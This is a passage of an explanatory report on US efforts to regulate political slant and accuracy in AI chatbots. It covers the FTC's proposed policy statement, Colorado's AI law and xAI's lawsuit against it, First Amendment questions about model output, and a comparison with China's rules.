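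The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the official record still listed as proposed at the end of August 2026. No court appears to have ruled on the FTC's theory or on the two purchasing principles.

### The case for the proposal

Users can't easily detect hidden steering, because someone who asks a question can't compare the answer with the one another person received. The proposal would let a company build a conservative, progressive or religious chatbot as long as it told users about the slant. On this view, the rule protects choice, because people can choose between models with different slants only if companies label them honestly.

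The theory fits the hidden political instruction to Grok that xAI reported in May 2025, because xAI promotes Grok as truth-seeking. It could also fit a Chinese model sold to Americans as accurate but trained to follow China's political rules.

FDD supports the proposal but thinks it overlooks foreign governments. The group wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by an adversary such as China, Russia or Iran. This would be fairly easy for pages found in a live search but much harder for state media in the training data, because developers usually can't trace an answer to particular documents. The studies of state media suggest that influence through training data could be the larger problem in some languages.

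### Objections from both left and right

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers have no unaltered model to return to, because post-training always involves choices about which answers are better. The groups deny that a model's behaviour as a whole can be "accurate", although it can get individual facts right or wrong. They also criticise the FTC for citing no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect, even though the agency requires companies to have evidence for their claims.

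That objection is stronger against a general standard of accuracy than against particular cases. An instruction to insert a political claim into unrelated answers is easy to identify, whatever one thinks of post-training. The FTC acknowledges that the line may be difficult to draw, but holds that a system crosses it by putting one ideological aim above everything else. Most of the slant that researchers have measured is far milder than that, and developers may not have intended it.

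Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, object that the FTC has never policed the objectivity of encyclopedias or news, even though the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised in 1922 to be free of political or religious bias "of any kind". In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because the agency would have had to judge the news itself. Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC could act against an AI service that recommends products because of a hidden payment, or that makes false promises about preventing disease.

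The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, agrees with part of the government's case. Its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, and warns that companies can't build fifty versions of a model. R Street wants Congress to set a national framework, but it opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government and sees the FTC's interest in companies' ideological aims as a threat of such policing.

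Vague rules can also change companies' behaviour without any court case. An FTC investigation is expensive, so a developer might alter its model to please whichever party controls the agency. The three digital rights groups warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

### Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of a state law that might require deception is Colorado's 2024 law, which required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI argued that the law compelled speech, burdened users' speech rights, interfered with interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection.

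The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on the equal protection argument. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended gaps between groups, yet exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act". If that is right, the First Amendment would protect developers from the FTC as well as from Colorado, so it would be awkward for the federal government to adopt xAI's free speech argument too.

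On 14 May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. Companies must tell people when they use such a tool, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Developers must tell their business customers about the tool's intended uses and known risks.

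The FTC still objects, because the new law could make a developer liable when a customer's use of its product leads to discrimination. The three digital rights groups reply that this liability applies only to uses the developer intended or advertised, and only to discrimination that state law already forbids. The law also excludes systems not meant for such decisions, so it would rarely affect a chatbot's answers about politics.

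The case has not produced a ruling on whether the law is constitutional. On 27 April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case and gave xAI until 28 days after the state finishes its rules to ask again for an order blocking the law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was suspended and that the state scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October.

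### A hiring tool under both kinds of law

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to choose 60 of 200 applicants for interviews. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and the tool picks 40 from A and 20 from B. B's selection rate is 20%, half of A's 40%. Under a traditional rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 80% is a sign of possible discrimination. If the developer changes the tool so that it picks 33 from A and 27 from B, seven places move from A to B and the ratio rises to about 82%.

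Whether this change distorts a "truthful" output depends on why group B scored lower. If the tool had marked down applicants for writing in African American English, correcting that makes the scores fairer and more accurate. If the original scores correctly predicted who would do the job well, the employer now gets worse predictions than it expected. The FTC could call that deceptive if the developer did not disclose it.

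Many real cases would fall between these two. A tool trained on past promotions may predict very accurately whom managers would promote, while repeating any prejudice the managers had. Calling its scores truthful assumes that promotion is a fair measure of ability.

Developers can avoid the conflict by finding a measure that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap between groups, or by telling employers that the tool limits such gaps. They can't add points for one group, because federal law has barred employers since 1991 from adjusting test scores by race or sex. Disclosure should answer the charge of deception, although Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether a general statement about complying with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

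The FTC's claim to override state law is also weak for now, because a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and doesn't have the force of law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a close precedent from 2008, when the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce principles from its internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010. A state law that required companies to lie to consumers might conflict with Section 5, but the groups argue that the FTC has not identified one.

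### Whether a model's answers are protected speech

The First Amendment argument for developers relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Court reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but the Court said it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression". A developer can claim to make similar editorial judgements when it chooses training data, grades answers and writes a system prompt.

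The comparison has limits. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts without striking down either law, and it left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a choice still belongs to the company's owners if they leave it to an AI system. A model also writes new text that nobody at the company has read. A developer's claim of editorial judgement is therefore stronger for a deliberate rule, such as giving both sides of a dispute, than for a slant it never noticed.

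Users have a separate right to receive information, which doesn't depend on whether a model or its developer is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. By the same reasoning, an American may have a right to read a slanted chatbot's answers, even if the slant comes from a foreign government.

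In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was less willing to treat output as speech. A mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with it extensively, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue and said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech, but she allowed it to raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other courts don't have to follow it.

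If output is not speech, the FTC has much more freedom to regulate slant, but so do Colorado and every later administration. The FTC can also defend its proposal without arguing that output is not speech, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. If a company advertised that its chatbot had no political instructions and the system prompt contained some, the FTC could show the claim was false by reading the prompt. But if the company promised only to be fair or objective, the FTC would have to decide which political answers are fair, a judgement that government may not make under *Moody*.

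The required disclosures raise a similar problem. Courts let the government make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", but a statement that a company puts ideology above accuracy is neither factual nor uncontroversial. The three digital rights groups think a requirement to publish system prompts would be safer, because the text already exists and the company wouldn't have to describe its own beliefs. Published prompts would reveal an instruction like the one given to Grok, but not a slant the model learned in training.

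The government has more freedom when it buys a model for its own use. An agency can choose a product that suits its work, just as it can choose books for its staff, and the three groups concede that the 2025 purchasing order may well be lawful for this reason. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not use funding to control what organisations said outside the programme it was paying for. Requiring a neutral model for federal offices is therefore easier to defend than requiring a seller to change the model that everyone else uses.

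### How the Chinese and American rules differ

Officials in both countries describe their rules in terms of accuracy and have listed political ideas they dislike, but the legal powers behind the rules are very different.

| | China's 2023 rules | US purchasing principles | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public AI services in mainland China | Sellers of language models to federal agencies | Companies that market AI systems in the US |
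| What is forbidden | Content that threatens the political order, even if true | Untruthful answers and hidden partisan judgements | Undisclosed steering away from what users expect |
| When officials check | Before and after release | When buying and during the contract | After release, case by case |
| Whether a company may keep its slant | No, if it breaks the political rules | Yes, in products for other customers | Yes, with a prominent notice |
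| Status | In force | In force | Proposed |

China's rules control which political answers the public can get from a lawful service. An American company can refuse the federal government's terms and still sell its model to everyone else. Under the FTC's proposal, it could keep a slanted model if it disclosed the slant. It could also challenge either rule in independent courts, while a Chinese provider is unlikely to persuade a court that the Communist Party's political standards violate its freedom of expression.

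The difference would shrink if US agencies used purchasing decisions or consumer protection law to punish particular views. A company that depends on federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for all customers than to maintain two versions, and an investigation can be expensive even if the company would win in court. Neither pressure requires the government to approve a model before release, but the result for users might be the same, because a developer that fears the government may make its model avoid some lawful opinions.
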